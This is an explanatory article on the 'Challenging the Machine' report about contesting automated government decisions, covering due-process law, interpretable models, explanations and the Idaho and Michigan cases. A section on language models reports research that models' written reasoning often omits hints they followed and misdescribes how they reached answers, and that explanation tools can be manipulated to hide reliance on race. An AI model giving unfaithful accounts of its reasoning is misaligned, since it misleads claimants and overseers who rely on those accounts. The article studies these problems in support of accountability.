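# Susan Landau on Contesting Government AI Decisions: the "Challenging the Machine" Report

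## The workshop, its report and the legal right to challenge a decision

Government agencies in the United States are adopting automated systems to help decide who gets veterans' benefits, how much care a disabled person needs and whom to investigate. *Challenging the Machine* (2024), a report on a two-day workshop, is about people who think such a decision is wrong. Its central term is contestability, a person's ability to challenge a decision effectively, which includes knowing why the agency made it. The workshop's four organisers argue that the US Constitution often requires contestability, that agencies have to design for it from the start, and that decisions about individuals should not involve technology that cannot support it.

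Susan Landau studies privacy, surveillance and security at Tufts University, where she is Professor of Cyber Security and Policy in Computer Science. She previously worked at Google and Sun Microsystems. James X. Dempsey teaches at UC Berkeley's law school and served on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, from 2012 to 2017. Steven M. Bellovin is at Columbia University, and Ece Kamar runs Microsoft's AI Frontiers Lab, according to Tufts University's *Contestability in government-related AI systems*.

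### From the workshop to the report

In October 2023 President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on the safe development and use of AI. The workshop's organisers considered the order detailed but "largely aspirational", and wanted to turn it into guidance agencies could act on for one issue, how individuals can challenge government decisions. The workshop met on 24 and 25 January 2024. The Hewlett Foundation and the National Science Foundation supported it, according to the project page of Bellovin, Dempsey and colleagues. Officials, technology company staff, academics, advocates and litigators attended, as did a woman with severe physical disabilities who had struggled to challenge an automated assessment by Idaho's Medicaid agency.

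The organisers' 17 recommendations came out on 1 March as Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems*. Ten days later, Dempsey and Landau summarised them in *Challenging the Machine*, an article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security. They explained that the recommendations could not wait for the full report because agencies were deploying AI too hastily. The full report followed on 14 June, after the White House budget office had issued M-24-10, its memo on federal agencies' use of AI. On 21 June, a second Lawfare article by Landau and Dempsey (2024), also titled *Challenging the Machine*, highlighted what they thought most important in the discussion.

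The organisers acknowledge the limits of the workshop and its report. Remarks in *Challenging the Machine* are anonymous, so readers cannot tell whether a point came from an agency official, an engineer or a lawyer who sues agencies. Key AI developers did not attend, which matters most for the engineering argument. Landau and Dempsey write that experts at the workshop agreed that agencies can have both the most advanced technology and contestability, but those developers were not there to confirm or dispute this. The recommendations draw on the discussion but are the organisers' own, not a consensus of the participants.

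### Notice, a hearing and benefits as property

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law, and the Fourteenth Amendment puts the same limit on the states. At a minimum, due process requires the government to give people notice of what it intends to do to them and an opportunity to be heard before the matter is final.

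In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that the Due Process Clause protects welfare payments. New York City residents had sued after officials stopped their aid or threatened to. The city sent recipients a letter with its reasons and gave them seven days to ask a higher official for a review. They could send that official a written statement but could not appear in person, and they could get a full hearing only after the money had stopped. Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, reasoned that the law entitles everyone who meets its conditions to the benefit, which makes the benefit "more like 'property' than a 'gratuity'". The state therefore had to give recipients a hearing before it cut them off. They had to be able to speak to the decision maker, present evidence, confront hostile witnesses and bring a lawyer if they could find one. An impartial official then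 had to give reasons for the decision and cite the evidence behind them.

Brennan also required that the hearing fit "the capacities and circumstances of those who are to be heard". Most welfare recipients could not write well enough to argue a case on paper, so a right to send in a statement was of little use to them. Landau and colleagues quote Brennan's words to support their demand that a notice about an automated decision make sense to the person who receives it.

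They also rely on an older case about notice. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank & Trust Co.* (1950) concerned a New York company that had pooled 113 trusts in one fund and asked a court to approve its accounts. Approval would end the beneficiaries' right to sue over mismanagement. The company announced the proceeding in a local newspaper without naming the beneficiaries, which was all that state law required. The Court accepted this for people the company had no means of finding, but held that it should have written to those whose addresses it had on file. The Court said notice must be "reasonably calculated" to tell people about the case and let them object, and that a "mere gesture" is not enough.

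The main issue in *Mullane* was whether the notice would arrive. In Lawfare, Dempsey and Landau also cite the case for the principle that notice must be understandable. The opinion gives them some support, because the Court added that notice must reasonably convey the required information. A lower court's decision in *Ortiz v. Eichler* is clearer authority. In that 1985 case, a federal trial court in Delaware called for written notice in terms "comprehensible to the claimant". The difference between receiving notice and understanding it matters for automated decisions, because a letter that reports only a score and a result gives the person nothing to answer.

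### How much process is due

*Goldberg* did not give everyone a hearing before every cut. George Eldridge had received Social Security disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency, after reading reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant, concluded that he was no longer disabled, and his payments stopped. He wanted a hearing first, as welfare recipients now had. He lost, by six votes to two according to FindLaw. Justice Lewis Powell, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), set out three factors for courts to weigh when they decide how much procedure the Constitution demands:

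- the private interest that the government's action affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure will take that interest away by mistake, and how much an added safeguard would probably help;
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of the safeguard.

Disability benefits, Powell reasoned, do not depend on financial need, so losing them is less likely to leave a person destitute, though he conceded that a recipient could wait more than a year for a final decision. The question was also a medical one, which doctors' written reports can usually settle without live testimony. He also gave weight to the agency's policy of giving a recipient's representative full access to all the information it had relied on, which meant Eldridge could see the case against him and respond to it.

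Suppose a state uses a scoring tool to reassess disabled people and cuts one woman's home care, which Landau and Dempsey describe as help with eating, dressing, bathing and using the toilet. Her interest in keeping that care is strong, arguably stronger than Eldridge's interest in his benefits, because he would have received back payments if he had eventually won, while the care she misses can't be provided retroactively. The risk of a mistake depends on the tool. If the agency cannot say which of her answers lowered the score, she lacks the access to its reasoning that reassured Powell, and an added safeguard such as disclosure of the inputs and reasons would do much to reduce that risk. A court would weigh these factors against the cost of explanations and hearings across the whole caseload.

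The agency could reply that due process rules, as Powell wrote, follow the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". A low average error rate would therefore count in the agency's favour even if the tool was badly wrong about her. The test also does not dictate any particular procedure. Justice Hugo Black had raised this problem in his *Goldberg* dissent, objecting that nothing in the majority's weighing indicated "what tomorrow's balance will be". Six years later, the Court weighed the interests again and ruled for the government. Both cases concerned people who were already receiving benefits, and neither settled what the government owes a first-time applicant. Landau and her colleagues accordingly write that contestability is "often" a constitutional requirement, and that the statutes behind particular programs may demand specific procedures of their own.

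### Why adopting a tool resembles making a rule

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how federal agencies act, also lets a court set aside an agency decision that is arbitrary, lacks substantial evidence or exceeds the agency's legal authority. Landau and her colleagues borrow this language to define a wrong output, so a system's output can be wrong in their sense even if the software ran exactly as its programmers intended.

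The Act also separates deciding a case from making a rule. In a case, the agency applies existing law to one person's facts, and that person gets to respond. When the agency makes a rule that will apply to everyone in later cases, it generally has to publish a proposal, take public comments and explain its choice.

The legal primer in *Challenging the Machine* likens an agency's adoption of a scoring tool to rulemaking, though the agency may think of the tool as office equipment. Whoever sets up the tool decides which facts count, how much each one weighs and where the cutoff falls, and those choices then govern thousands of cases. At her own hearing, the woman with the home care can show that the tool had her diagnosis wrong. It is much harder to show that the tool gives diagnoses the wrong weight, because that takes data about other people. Even if she wins, the agency may correct her file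 and leave the formula alone. That is why Landau and colleagues ask for public notice before an agency decides to automate, and for consultation during development, so that advocates can challenge a faulty system before it harms many people.

The comparison works better as an argument about what agencies ought to do than as a claim about what the law requires. The Act's rulemaking section exempts matters relating to loans, grants and benefits from the comment procedure, and the Act does not bind state agencies, which administer Medicaid.

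### What contestability adds to explanation

Landau and colleagues hold that contestability is more than transparency (disclosure of how a system works) or explanation (reasons for a particular output), though discussions of automated decisions often equate it with one of these. They agree that people need meaningful explanations. But an applicant may receive a clear and accurate account of why a system turned her down and still be unable to do anything about it, perhaps because she cannot afford a lawyer or take time off work, or because the official who hears her appeal will look only at the factors the system has already counted. A model whose own logic a person can read helps her understand the reasons but does not help with the appeal. Machine learning researchers and lawyers can also mean different things by "explanation".

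What a person has to prove depends on what went wrong, and so designers need to know the possible errors in advance. Landau and colleagues name five sources, and allow that there may be others:

1. The developers trained the system on inaccurate, biased or irrelevant data.
2. The automated part of the system does not properly reflect the law, policy or rules of the program.
3. The data about the individual are inaccurate, incomplete, or accurate but irrelevant.
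4. The machine's recommendation is unclear, and the human who reads it misinterprets it.
5. The tool is probabilistic and gets a certain percentage of cases wrong even when everyone does everything perfectly.

Errors in personal data are the easiest for people to catch themselves. A man whose file omits a diagnosis can bring a letter from his doctor. To show that the training data were skewed, his advocate would need the agency's records of how the developers built the system, and probably an expert to read them. To find a conflict between the software and the statute, someone who knows the statute has to see the software's criteria. To find an official's misreading, the person has to be able to compare the machine's output with the official's interpretation of it. Probabilistic error is hard to contest because the answer can be wrong for this person even when the data and rules are right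 and the official was careful. He would need to know the tool's error rate and have a chance to show by other evidence that his case is one of the errors.

### Which systems the recommendations cover

The organisers define an "advanced automated system" as a combination of technology, people, policy and data. Their examples include systems used for hiring, allocating police resources, determining Medicaid eligibility and choosing enforcement targets. The recommendations apply whether or not the technology is AI, so they cover an old-fashioned formula that calculates hours of care as well as a neural network. Landau and colleagues also want federal officials to require contestability from states that run federal programs and from private companies whose products, such as credit scores, the government uses in dealing with individuals. They distinguish these systems from analytics that improve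 an agency's back-office operations without affecting anyone's rights.

The recommendations also cover decision support, meaning automated output that a human uses to make the final decision. As far as Landau and Dempsey could determine in June 2024, no federal agency was using or planning to use AI to make final decisions about individuals without a human. Recommendations limited to fully automated decisions would therefore have applied to almost nothing in the federal government.

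Landau and Dempsey give the example of an application for a federal loan guarantee. An automated system gives the applicant a credit score of 580, and the program's rule allows approval only for scores above 580, so the loan officer refuses. Formally, a human made the decision, but the score and the rule left the officer no discretion. They conclude that this is "effectively a decision made by the algorithm".

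The applicant has to challenge either the score, which may be based on a debt she has already paid, or the cutoff, which is set by the program's policy and not by the scoring system. Even the smallest error in the score can lead to a denial, since the same officer could have approved her at 581. Appealing to the officer's judgment would not help, because the rule doesn't let the officer weigh other evidence that she would repay. If it did, she would have a human decision to contest, although an officer with a long queue might well have followed the score anyway.

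## Making an automated decision understandable to the person it affects

An applicant who was refused a loan because of a score of 580 can dispute the score only if someone tells her that it was the reason and what went into it. Three recommendations in *Challenging the Machine* address this problem. Recommendation 1 requires notice, Recommendation 2 requires designers to choose a technique that affected people can understand, and Recommendation 8 requires agencies to be able to reproduce a decision when someone challenges it.

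### What a notice has to contain

Under Recommendation 1, an agency would give public notice before deciding to automate, and would also tell each person that an automated process wholly or partly decided their case. Due process requires notice that people can understand, so the organisers want the individual notice to explain how the agency reached its decision and what the person would have to present to contest it.

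Telling people what to present is the hardest part for an agency. Suppose the agency writes to the woman receiving home care that an automated assessment has set her hours at 20 a week. She knows that a system was involved, but not what to do about it. A better letter might add that her hours fell because the assessor recorded that she can dress without help, and that a statement from her doctor could correct this. The agency can write that sentence only if its staff can find out which answer lowered her hours, which depends on choices the system's designers made long before.

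If the notice does not explain the decision well enough, advocates may have to investigate how developers built the system. The organisers suggest that datasheets and model cards could help. Developers use them to record details such as where the training data came from and how the model performed in tests. If these documents are not enough, advocates may ask for the code and data, but a vendor may resist by claiming that they are trade secrets.

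Recommendation 2 therefore starts with the decision whether to automate at all. If a system could deny someone a loan or a benefit, or subject them to closer police scrutiny, designers "must choose a technique or technology understandable (e.g., interpretable)" by the people affected and their representatives. An inherently interpretable model, whose logic a person can follow, clearly qualifies. The wording leaves open whether an opaque model with an explanation attached also qualifies. The workshop did not settle this either. Participants strongly agreed that people need to understand a model to contest its decisions, but they did not agree on what understanding a model means technically.

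### Fixed rules and learned models

When a system applies fixed rules, most disputes are about the facts or how a rule was applied. *Challenging the Machine* gives the examples of someone who says "My age is 66, not 65" and someone born in 1954 who objects that full Social Security benefits should start in 2020, not 2021. If the law leaves the agency some discretion, a person can also object to the procedure it chose, for instance because the procedure disadvantages one group.

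Developers build a learned model by running an algorithm over records of past cases, usually a very large number of them. The algorithm finds patterns that go with a certain outcome, and the model uses them to predict that outcome in new cases. The records may have nothing to do with the person whose case the agency is deciding. She can still dispute the facts of her own case, but she may also have grounds to dispute the training data, the outcome the developers chose to predict and the features (the pieces of information about each person) they gave the model.

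One health program chose patients for extra help by predicting their future costs. Past spending on Black patients understated how ill they were. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied the program in 2019 and concluded that predicting health needs instead would have doubled the number of Black patients it recommended. The program could wrongly pass over a patient even if her file had no errors and the forecast of her costs was accurate, because the developers had chosen the wrong thing to predict.

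In another case, a model learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true, but only because hospitals had quickly moved the asthma patients to intensive care, and the model had no feature for that. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to admit, a patient who proved that she had asthma would have reduced her chance of being admitted.

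A learned model thus gives people more grounds for objection than a fixed rule does, and less chance of knowing that they have them.

### A stroke model in seven lines

*Challenging the Machine* gives a list of rules that predicts strokes as an example of an interpretable model. The list comes from *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis* (Letham, Rudin and colleagues, 2015), which used Medicaid claims for 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Of these patients, 1,786 had a stroke within a year of diagnosis. The method first collects conditions, alone or in pairs, that are common enough in the data to be informative. It then searches for an ordered list of them that predicts strokes well, favoring short lists. A patient's predicted risk is the one listed beside the first rule that applies to them.

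| Line | Condition | Stroke risk within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hemiplegia (paralysis of one side of the body) and over 60 | 58.9% |
| 2 | Cerebrovascular disorder (indicating an earlier stroke) | 47.8% |
| 3 | Transient ischaemic attack (a "mini-stroke") | 23.8% |
| 4 | Blocked or narrowed carotid artery without infarction (tissue death) | 15.8% |
| 5 | Altered state of consciousness and over 60 | 16.0% |
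| 6 | Aged 70 or under | 4.6% |
| 7 | Everyone else | 8.7% |

*Challenging the Machine* gives the same rules and percentages as the original paper, but it lists 4,418 medical factors, apparently a misprint for the 4,148 that Letham and colleagues considered.

A 65-year-old man's file might record a transient ischaemic attack (a mini-stroke) and none of the other listed conditions. Lines 1 and 2 do not apply to him and line 3 does, so his risk is rated at 23.8%. If the record is a mistake, line 6 applies instead and the rating falls to 4.6%. He can see that this entry decides his rating and that a letter from his doctor would correct it. He can also see that the correction would make no difference if his file rightly showed a cerebrovascular disorder as well, because line 2 would then rate him at 47.8% with or without the mini-stroke.

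The list also makes some of its weaknesses easy to find. A man of 59 who is paralysed on one side after a brain injury, and has no other listed condition, matches no rule until line 6 and gets 4.6%. At 62 he would get 58.9%. A doctor reading the list would object at once. The researchers allowed age cutoffs only at 50, 60, 70 and 80.

Other weaknesses do not appear in the seven lines. Letham and colleagues included only patients with a full year of records after their diagnosis, which may have left out people who died during that year. A challenger needs the documentation to discover this. The ratings are also probabilities, so about three quarters of patients rated at 23.8% would not have a stroke within the year.

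### What readability costs in accuracy

If a readable model is less accurate, following Recommendation 2 will lead to more wrong decisions in the first place. *Challenging the Machine* describes this trade-off in popular machine learning techniques. It then presents the stroke list as both easier to understand and more accurate than other machine learning systems, which would make it an exception.

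The original results do not quite support that. Letham and colleagues measured how often a method ranks a patient who had a stroke above one who did not, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The readable list scored 0.756. It beat two scores that doctors work out by hand (0.721 and 0.677) and two kinds of decision tree (both 0.704), and roughly tied with support vector machines (0.753). But logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors, scored 0.767, and random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, scored 0.774. The researchers' method reached 0.775 when it averaged over many lists, but nobody could read that average as a set of rules.

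Readability therefore reduced accuracy here, but by less than two pairs of patients in a hundred. Cynthia Rudin, one of the paper's co-authors, argued in a 2019 article that designers should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones. Landau and her colleagues list that article among their resources, and this small gap supports its advice better than the workshop report's overstatement does. The scores also measure accuracy before anyone has objected. If patients can find and correct a false entry when an agency uses the list, but not when it uses a random forest, the list might produce fewer wrong decisions, though the study did not test this.

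It tested only one medical problem, though, and its data were in a convenient form, since each drug or diagnosis was either in a patient's record or not. Much of what agencies have to read, such as doctors' letters and case notes, is not in that form.

### Explaining an opaque model afterwards

After an opaque model gives its output, an agency can add an approximate account of why, called a post hoc explanation. A local explanation covers one person's result, while a global one describes how the model behaves in general. One common local method is to make many slightly altered copies of a person's file, run each through the model and fit a simple formula to the model's scores. The factors with the most weight in the formula are then given as the reasons. The woman in the home care case needs a local explanation for her appeal, while an official deciding whether the system is ready for use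 would want a global one.

Both kinds of explanation simplify the model and may not match how it produces its decisions. Suppose the explanation gives the woman's mobility as the main reason for the cut, but the model's output depended mostly on something else. If she gets her doctor to write about her mobility, the new evidence won't change the result.

The workshop summary in *Challenging the Machine* describes several other failures. Researchers have manipulated explanation tools so that a model that uses race, for example, appears to rely on innocuous features. A small change in a person's data can produce a very different explanation, so two people with nearly identical files might receive different reasons. Tools meant to identify the most influential features can also produce different lists, so a vendor could choose the tool whose results suit it. An applicant with no technical training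 would struggle to detect any of these problems. The summary leaves open whether a post hoc explanation can be both faithful to a complex model and simple enough for such a person to understand.

### Saying what would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. If a lender's system refuses a man who earns $40,000, the lender might tell him that the system would have approved him at $50,000. This gives him an income to work toward without requiring him to know how the model works.

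The advice can still mislead him. *Challenging the Machine* gives the example of a learned model that approves a loan at an income of $50,000, refuses it at $50,500 and approves it again at $51,000. If the man gets a raise to $50,500, the system refuses him, although what it told him was true. Learned models can behave this way because they follow whatever patterns are in the data, and a few defaults among past borrowers earning about $50,500 might be enough to produce the refusal. In a monotonic model, a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal if nothing else changes. Developers can impose this as a constraint during training. The workshop summary also recommends that the model's output change fairly smoothly, so that a small change in income does not cause a sudden jump in the interest rate.

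Hand-built models can fail this test too. Letham and colleagues point to CHA₂DS₂-VASc, one of the two doctors' scores they tested, which adds points for each risk factor. The study that calibrated it estimated a lower stroke risk at eight points (6.7%) than at seven (9.6%).

Even with a monotonic model, the man may be unable to make the proposed change. He might take a better-paid job but lose the benefit of his years with one employer, which had counted in his favour. The lender may also have updated the model by the time he reapplies, perhaps because other applicants acted on similar advice.

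In a benefits case, the person usually wants to correct the record rather than change her circumstances. If a woman learns from a counterfactual explanation that she would have kept her hours had she been unable to dress herself, she knows which entry mattered and can check what the assessor wrote. Agencies have a reason to be wary of such explanations, because less honest applicants can learn from them what to say at their next assessment.

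Explanations can also expose other people. A model retains information about its training data, and researchers have shown that an adversary can use explanations of this kind to extract some of it, such as whether a particular person's record was included. Such a leak is serious when the data comes from tax returns or veterans' medical files. *Challenging the Machine* says in one place that designers must ensure that such leaks cannot occur, and in another that they need to understand the trade-off between privacy and contestability. The second position is more realistic. The stroke list probably reveals little, since each condition on it covers a large group of patients, but a system that answers unlimited questions about an opaque model is harder to protect.

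### Whether language models can give their reasons

An agency that wants software to read doctors' letters will probably use a large language model, a system that learns from huge amounts of text and writes text in reply. Before it answers, the model can write out what seems to be its reasoning, step by step. Researchers call this a chain of thought, and an official could copy it into the notice as an explanation.

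Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that nobody should rely on such reasoning as an explanation without further checks. They call an explanation faithful if it identifies the factors that caused the answer and correctly describes how they did so. One test is to add a hint, such as a suggested answer, to a question. If the model follows the hint, its reasoning should mention it. In experiments on 2025 models that the paper reviews, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Other researchers looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku while it added 36 and 59. It was partly using something like a lookup table for numbers of about that size, but when they asked how it got the answer, it described carrying digits, as children learn to at school.

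A claimant's file can contain hints too. Suppose a caseworker once noted that a man was probably exaggerating. A model might follow the note but write a page of reasons about his medical tests. He would respond to those reasons and never learn that the note had counted against him.

The evidence is mixed. Barez and colleagues acknowledge work cautioning that hint tests can overstate the problem. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task, but that a model may keep writing long after it has reached an answer. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. An agency would therefore have to test its own system on the kind of cases it handles. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be more self-consistent, describes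 a suitable test in which the factor given as decisive in the reasoning is changed to see whether the answer changes accordingly. An agency could try this on a claimant's file before sending the notice.

Newer models may be harder to check by reading what they write. Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) at the AI company Anthropic, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also announces that the team has shifted from trying to understand neural networks completely to safety work that could bring benefits within 18 months. Smith and colleagues had described a similar change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

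Researchers have made more progress with translating a model's internal activity into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe that activity and a second copy to rebuild it from the description. Some descriptions revealed that a model had inferred a user's gender or occupation from context, which would interest a claimant who suspects discrimination. But the training rewards good reconstructions and does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. Lindsey considers such tools not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence in safety monitoring, and they should have to meet at least as high a standard in a benefits hearing.

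In a more promising design, the language model does not make the decision. *Lie to Me* describes a method in which a model translates a question into a computer program and the program works out the answer, so that anyone can check the steps. An agency could likewise have a language model read a doctor's letter and record "previous mini-stroke: yes", then use a readable list like the one above to produce the rating. The model could still misread the letter or miss something important in it, but the man could see the entry in his file and correct it.

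The organisers write that conscious design choices can ensure that advanced systems are contestable, perhaps more so than current ones. This is too strong as a claim about every system, and according to a footnote to the recommendations, some techniques may be incompatible with contestability. In the podcast *Contestability in Government AI Systems* (Lostri, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), Dempsey accepted that some systems may be inscrutable, but complained that people had pleaded complexity even for fairly simple welfare formulas. The stroke list supports the organisers' claim where the facts fit into a table, but the evidence so far is against it for a language model that decides a case and then writes its own reasons.

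### Reproducing a decision, even a wrong one

People often challenge a decision months after it was made, when the agency may already have updated its software. Under Recommendation 8, the same inputs must still produce the same output. Agencies therefore need to record which version they used, including its parameters, the numbers the model learned from the training data. The organisers also want them to document the training data, the assumptions behind the design and any later changes. Without these records, if a second run gives a different answer, nobody can tell whether the difference comes from the facts, the version or chance.

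For the stroke list, an agency would only have to keep seven lines and the patient's file. Language models are more difficult. They normally choose each word partly at random. Operators can turn this off, but Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that the outputs still vary in practice, even on the user's own hardware. One cause is that computers process requests in batches, and the batch size can slightly alter the arithmetic. Engineers can remove this variation, but an agency has to ask for it.

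An agency that rents a model over the internet may not know which model it used. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) says that users cannot currently check whether an answer came from the model the provider names or from a cheaper substitute. The company is developing cryptographic proofs that would tie each answer to a particular model. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that such a proof takes 70 to 95 times the normal computation with the prototype. An agency could avoid most of this problem by running a fixed copy of a model on its own machines.

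None of this makes a decision correct. If the 65-year-old's file wrongly records a mini-stroke, the list will rate him at 23.8% every time. An official who reruns it and gets the same figure has confirmed only that the software and the file haven't changed. The records become useful to the man when the agency runs the same version without the disputed entry and gets 4.6%.

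## Giving people a real chance to overturn a decision

Even if the woman receiving home care finds out which answer lowered her hours, she still has to persuade someone with the power to restore them. An anonymous account in *Challenging the Machine* describes how hard that can be. The account covers benefits appeals in general, and its figures are not from any named state unless noted.

### From the letter to the hearing

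An appeal starts when someone gets a letter that cuts or ends their benefits without giving a useful reason. They may have only ten days to respond, counted from when the agency sent the letter, and may have to fax a form or go to an office in person. Poor people can get a lawyer only through legal aid, and Arkansas has 18,000 eligible people for every legal aid lawyer who might be able to help. The agency should keep paying benefits until the appeal is over, but state agencies and the Social Security Administration often get this wrong.

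A person contesting a decision may come to the hearing with an incomplete file and few ways to make the agency hand over what is missing. The agency may bring documents that her lawyer has never seen. *Goldberg* gave welfare recipients the right to confront hostile witnesses, but that right helps much less when a recipient doesn't know beforehand who the witnesses are or what they will say.

According to *Challenging the Machine*, fewer than 5% of appeals succeed, and the people who win usually have a lawyer. The report gives no source for this figure and does not specify which appeals it covers. A low success rate could mean that agencies are usually right, and people with lawyers may win more often because lawyers pick the stronger cases. But the way judges run some of these hearings suggests that people with good cases lose too.

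### When the algorithm replaces the legal test

In a hearing about home care under Medicaid, the legal test is medical necessity. A woman may be ready to explain that she needs two hours to get out of bed in the morning and an hour to bathe. But the administrative law judge hearing the appeal may rule that this is irrelevant and ask only whether the algorithm's inputs were correct on the day of the assessment.

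The assessment in the workshop account had 286 questions, but only 60 counted. She would have to show that the nurse had recorded a wrong answer to one of those 60. Unless someone explains the algorithm to her, she can only guess which questions counted, and a question picked at random has about a one in five chance of being one of them.

The judge replaces the legal test with the question of whether the algorithm was applied correctly, which the workshop summary calls criteria displacement. The judge may do this even if the state has never validated the tool. The person appealing can then win only by finding a mistake in her own data. She has no opportunity to argue that the formula gives too little weight to bathing, for example, even though the formula may be the reason she is getting too little care.

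Under Recommendation 9, automation must never replace the criteria set by law. A person with a due process right to contest a decision must be able to present evidence that is relevant to the legal standard but that the automated process left out. The judge would have to listen to the woman's account of her mornings and decide how much care she needs.

An agency could object that it adopted the tool so that people with the same needs would get the same hours, and that letting judges reconsider medical necessity makes the result depend on the judge again. This is a real drawback, but a judge could still start from the tool's score and ask whether the evidence shows that it is wrong for this person. Landau and colleagues write only that nobody should presume the tool's factors to be the sole way of proving medical necessity. Most recipients would never appeal, so the tool would still set their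 hours consistently.

### Fourteen years of litigation in Idaho

In 2011, Idaho adopted a new way to decide how much Medicaid would pay for disabled people's care at home. An assessor scored each person's need for help with activities such as eating and dressing, then entered the scores into a digital "Budget Tool", which calculated a budget. The state's legal aid office soon got many calls from people whose benefits had been sharply cut and who didn't know why.

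Lawyers filed *K.W. v. Armstrong* in January 2012, and it became a class action for thousands of adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities. The ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represents them, says on its *K.W. v. Armstrong* page that the state refused to disclose its formula, claiming it was a trade secret. Although the technology was not advanced, the lawyers had to fight to establish that the state was using an automated system at all, then to get the formula, and then the data behind it. They spent tens of thousands of dollars on experts to look for flaws.

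The lawyers obtained an injunction that stopped the cuts, and a federal appeals court upheld it in 2015. In March 2016 the federal trial court ruled that Idaho's system violated due process. According to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *Informal Notice of Rulemaking*, the court's reason was that the budget tool was unreliable. Disclosing the formula would not have fixed that problem by itself. The court also ruled that people must have access to proprietary information about the assessment, and that the state must make sure each of them has a suitable representative to help contest the result.

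The court approved a settlement in 2017. The National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho* reports that it lets people copy their whole assessment, including the assessor's scoring book, and requires the state to explain budget changes better. The state also had to write a "health and safety" standard for what a person must show to get a higher budget. The standard resembles Recommendation 9 because it lets people present needs that the formula missed. The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit* adds that the state will pay and train support staff to help with appeals. Until a new system is ready, each person keeps the highest budget they have had since July 2011.

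The new system was due in 2020, and the judge later set a final deadline of 2022 (ACLU of Idaho, *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool*, 2025). Idaho planned to assess people with a questionnaire called the Supports Intensity Scale, which 20 states were using, but wanted to keep the user's manual from the people it assessed. Magistrate Judge Candy Dale ruled in 2023 that the state must either disclose the manual to people who ask for it in budget appeals or find another vendor (Lutz, *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit*, 2023). The court wrote that relying on the questionnaire while hiding its manual "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process". Idaho asked the district judge to overturn the ruling and lost in March 2024.

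The plaintiffs blamed the delay on the department "dragging its feet", while the department blamed unforeseen problems, according to an order of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho. In December 2024 the judge appointed Ruby Moore, a disability advocate from Georgia, as Special Master to help the parties choose a new tool, according to the Idaho Council on Developmental Disabilities' *ICDD signs on to DRI Statement on the Department of Justice Memorandum*. By January 2026 the state was "back to square one" because the court had ordered a completely different model, according to the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026). The same document includes an option to take back money that legislators had approved in 2022 for services under the settlement. The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare lists a final recommendation for an assessment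 tool in February 2026 and information about a pilot in October, more than 14 years after the lawyers filed the case.

### Why winning one appeal changes so little

A successful appeal at best corrects one person's hours of care, so the next person with the same problem has to start again, perhaps without a lawyer. The judge sees only one file, so a fault in the formula looks like a dispute about one person's care. An agency could lose every well-argued appeal and still use a bad formula on everyone who did not appeal.

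Some faults do not show up in a single case. In 2023, Stanford researchers found that the Internal Revenue Service was auditing Black taxpayers at higher rates than their share of the population would predict. They attributed most of the disparity to the algorithm that selected returns for audit among people claiming a tax credit for low-paid workers. The agency's initial findings supported this. A taxpayer could not have discovered the disparity from her own audit, and if her return contained a mistake, she would have had nothing to appeal.

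The Idaho case shows that a class action can deal with this kind of fault. It stopped the cuts for people who had never filed an appeal and got the formula struck down. But it depended on lawyers willing to stay with the case for years, and it did not produce a working replacement. Landau and colleagues also want agencies to look for systemic faults themselves by monitoring how many challenges people bring and what kind (Recommendation 3), because a high rate may mean that the system needs to be redesigned or shut down.

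### What human review caught in Michigan and missed

Michigan's unemployment agency had such a warning about MiDAS, the system it used to detect fraud in benefit claims. By the time the agency finally audited the system, 64% of the fraud findings were under review or had been overturned on appeal, and the agency faced a federal lawsuit and pressure from the federal government.

*Challenging the Machine* gives figures for October 2013 to September 2015, citing a 2018 article by Robert Charette in *IEEE Spectrum*:

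| How the agency decided the case | Cases | Share later found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By algorithm alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

This comes to about 44,000 false findings of fraud, roughly 10,000 of them in cases that a person had been involved in.

The error rate was about half as high when people were involved, so they may well have caught some of the mistakes. But nobody assigned the cases at random, so the ones people worked on may have been different to begin with. "Some" involvement could also mean anything from a full investigation to a quick look. Either way, requiring a human to take part in every decision would not have been enough to protect people in Michigan.

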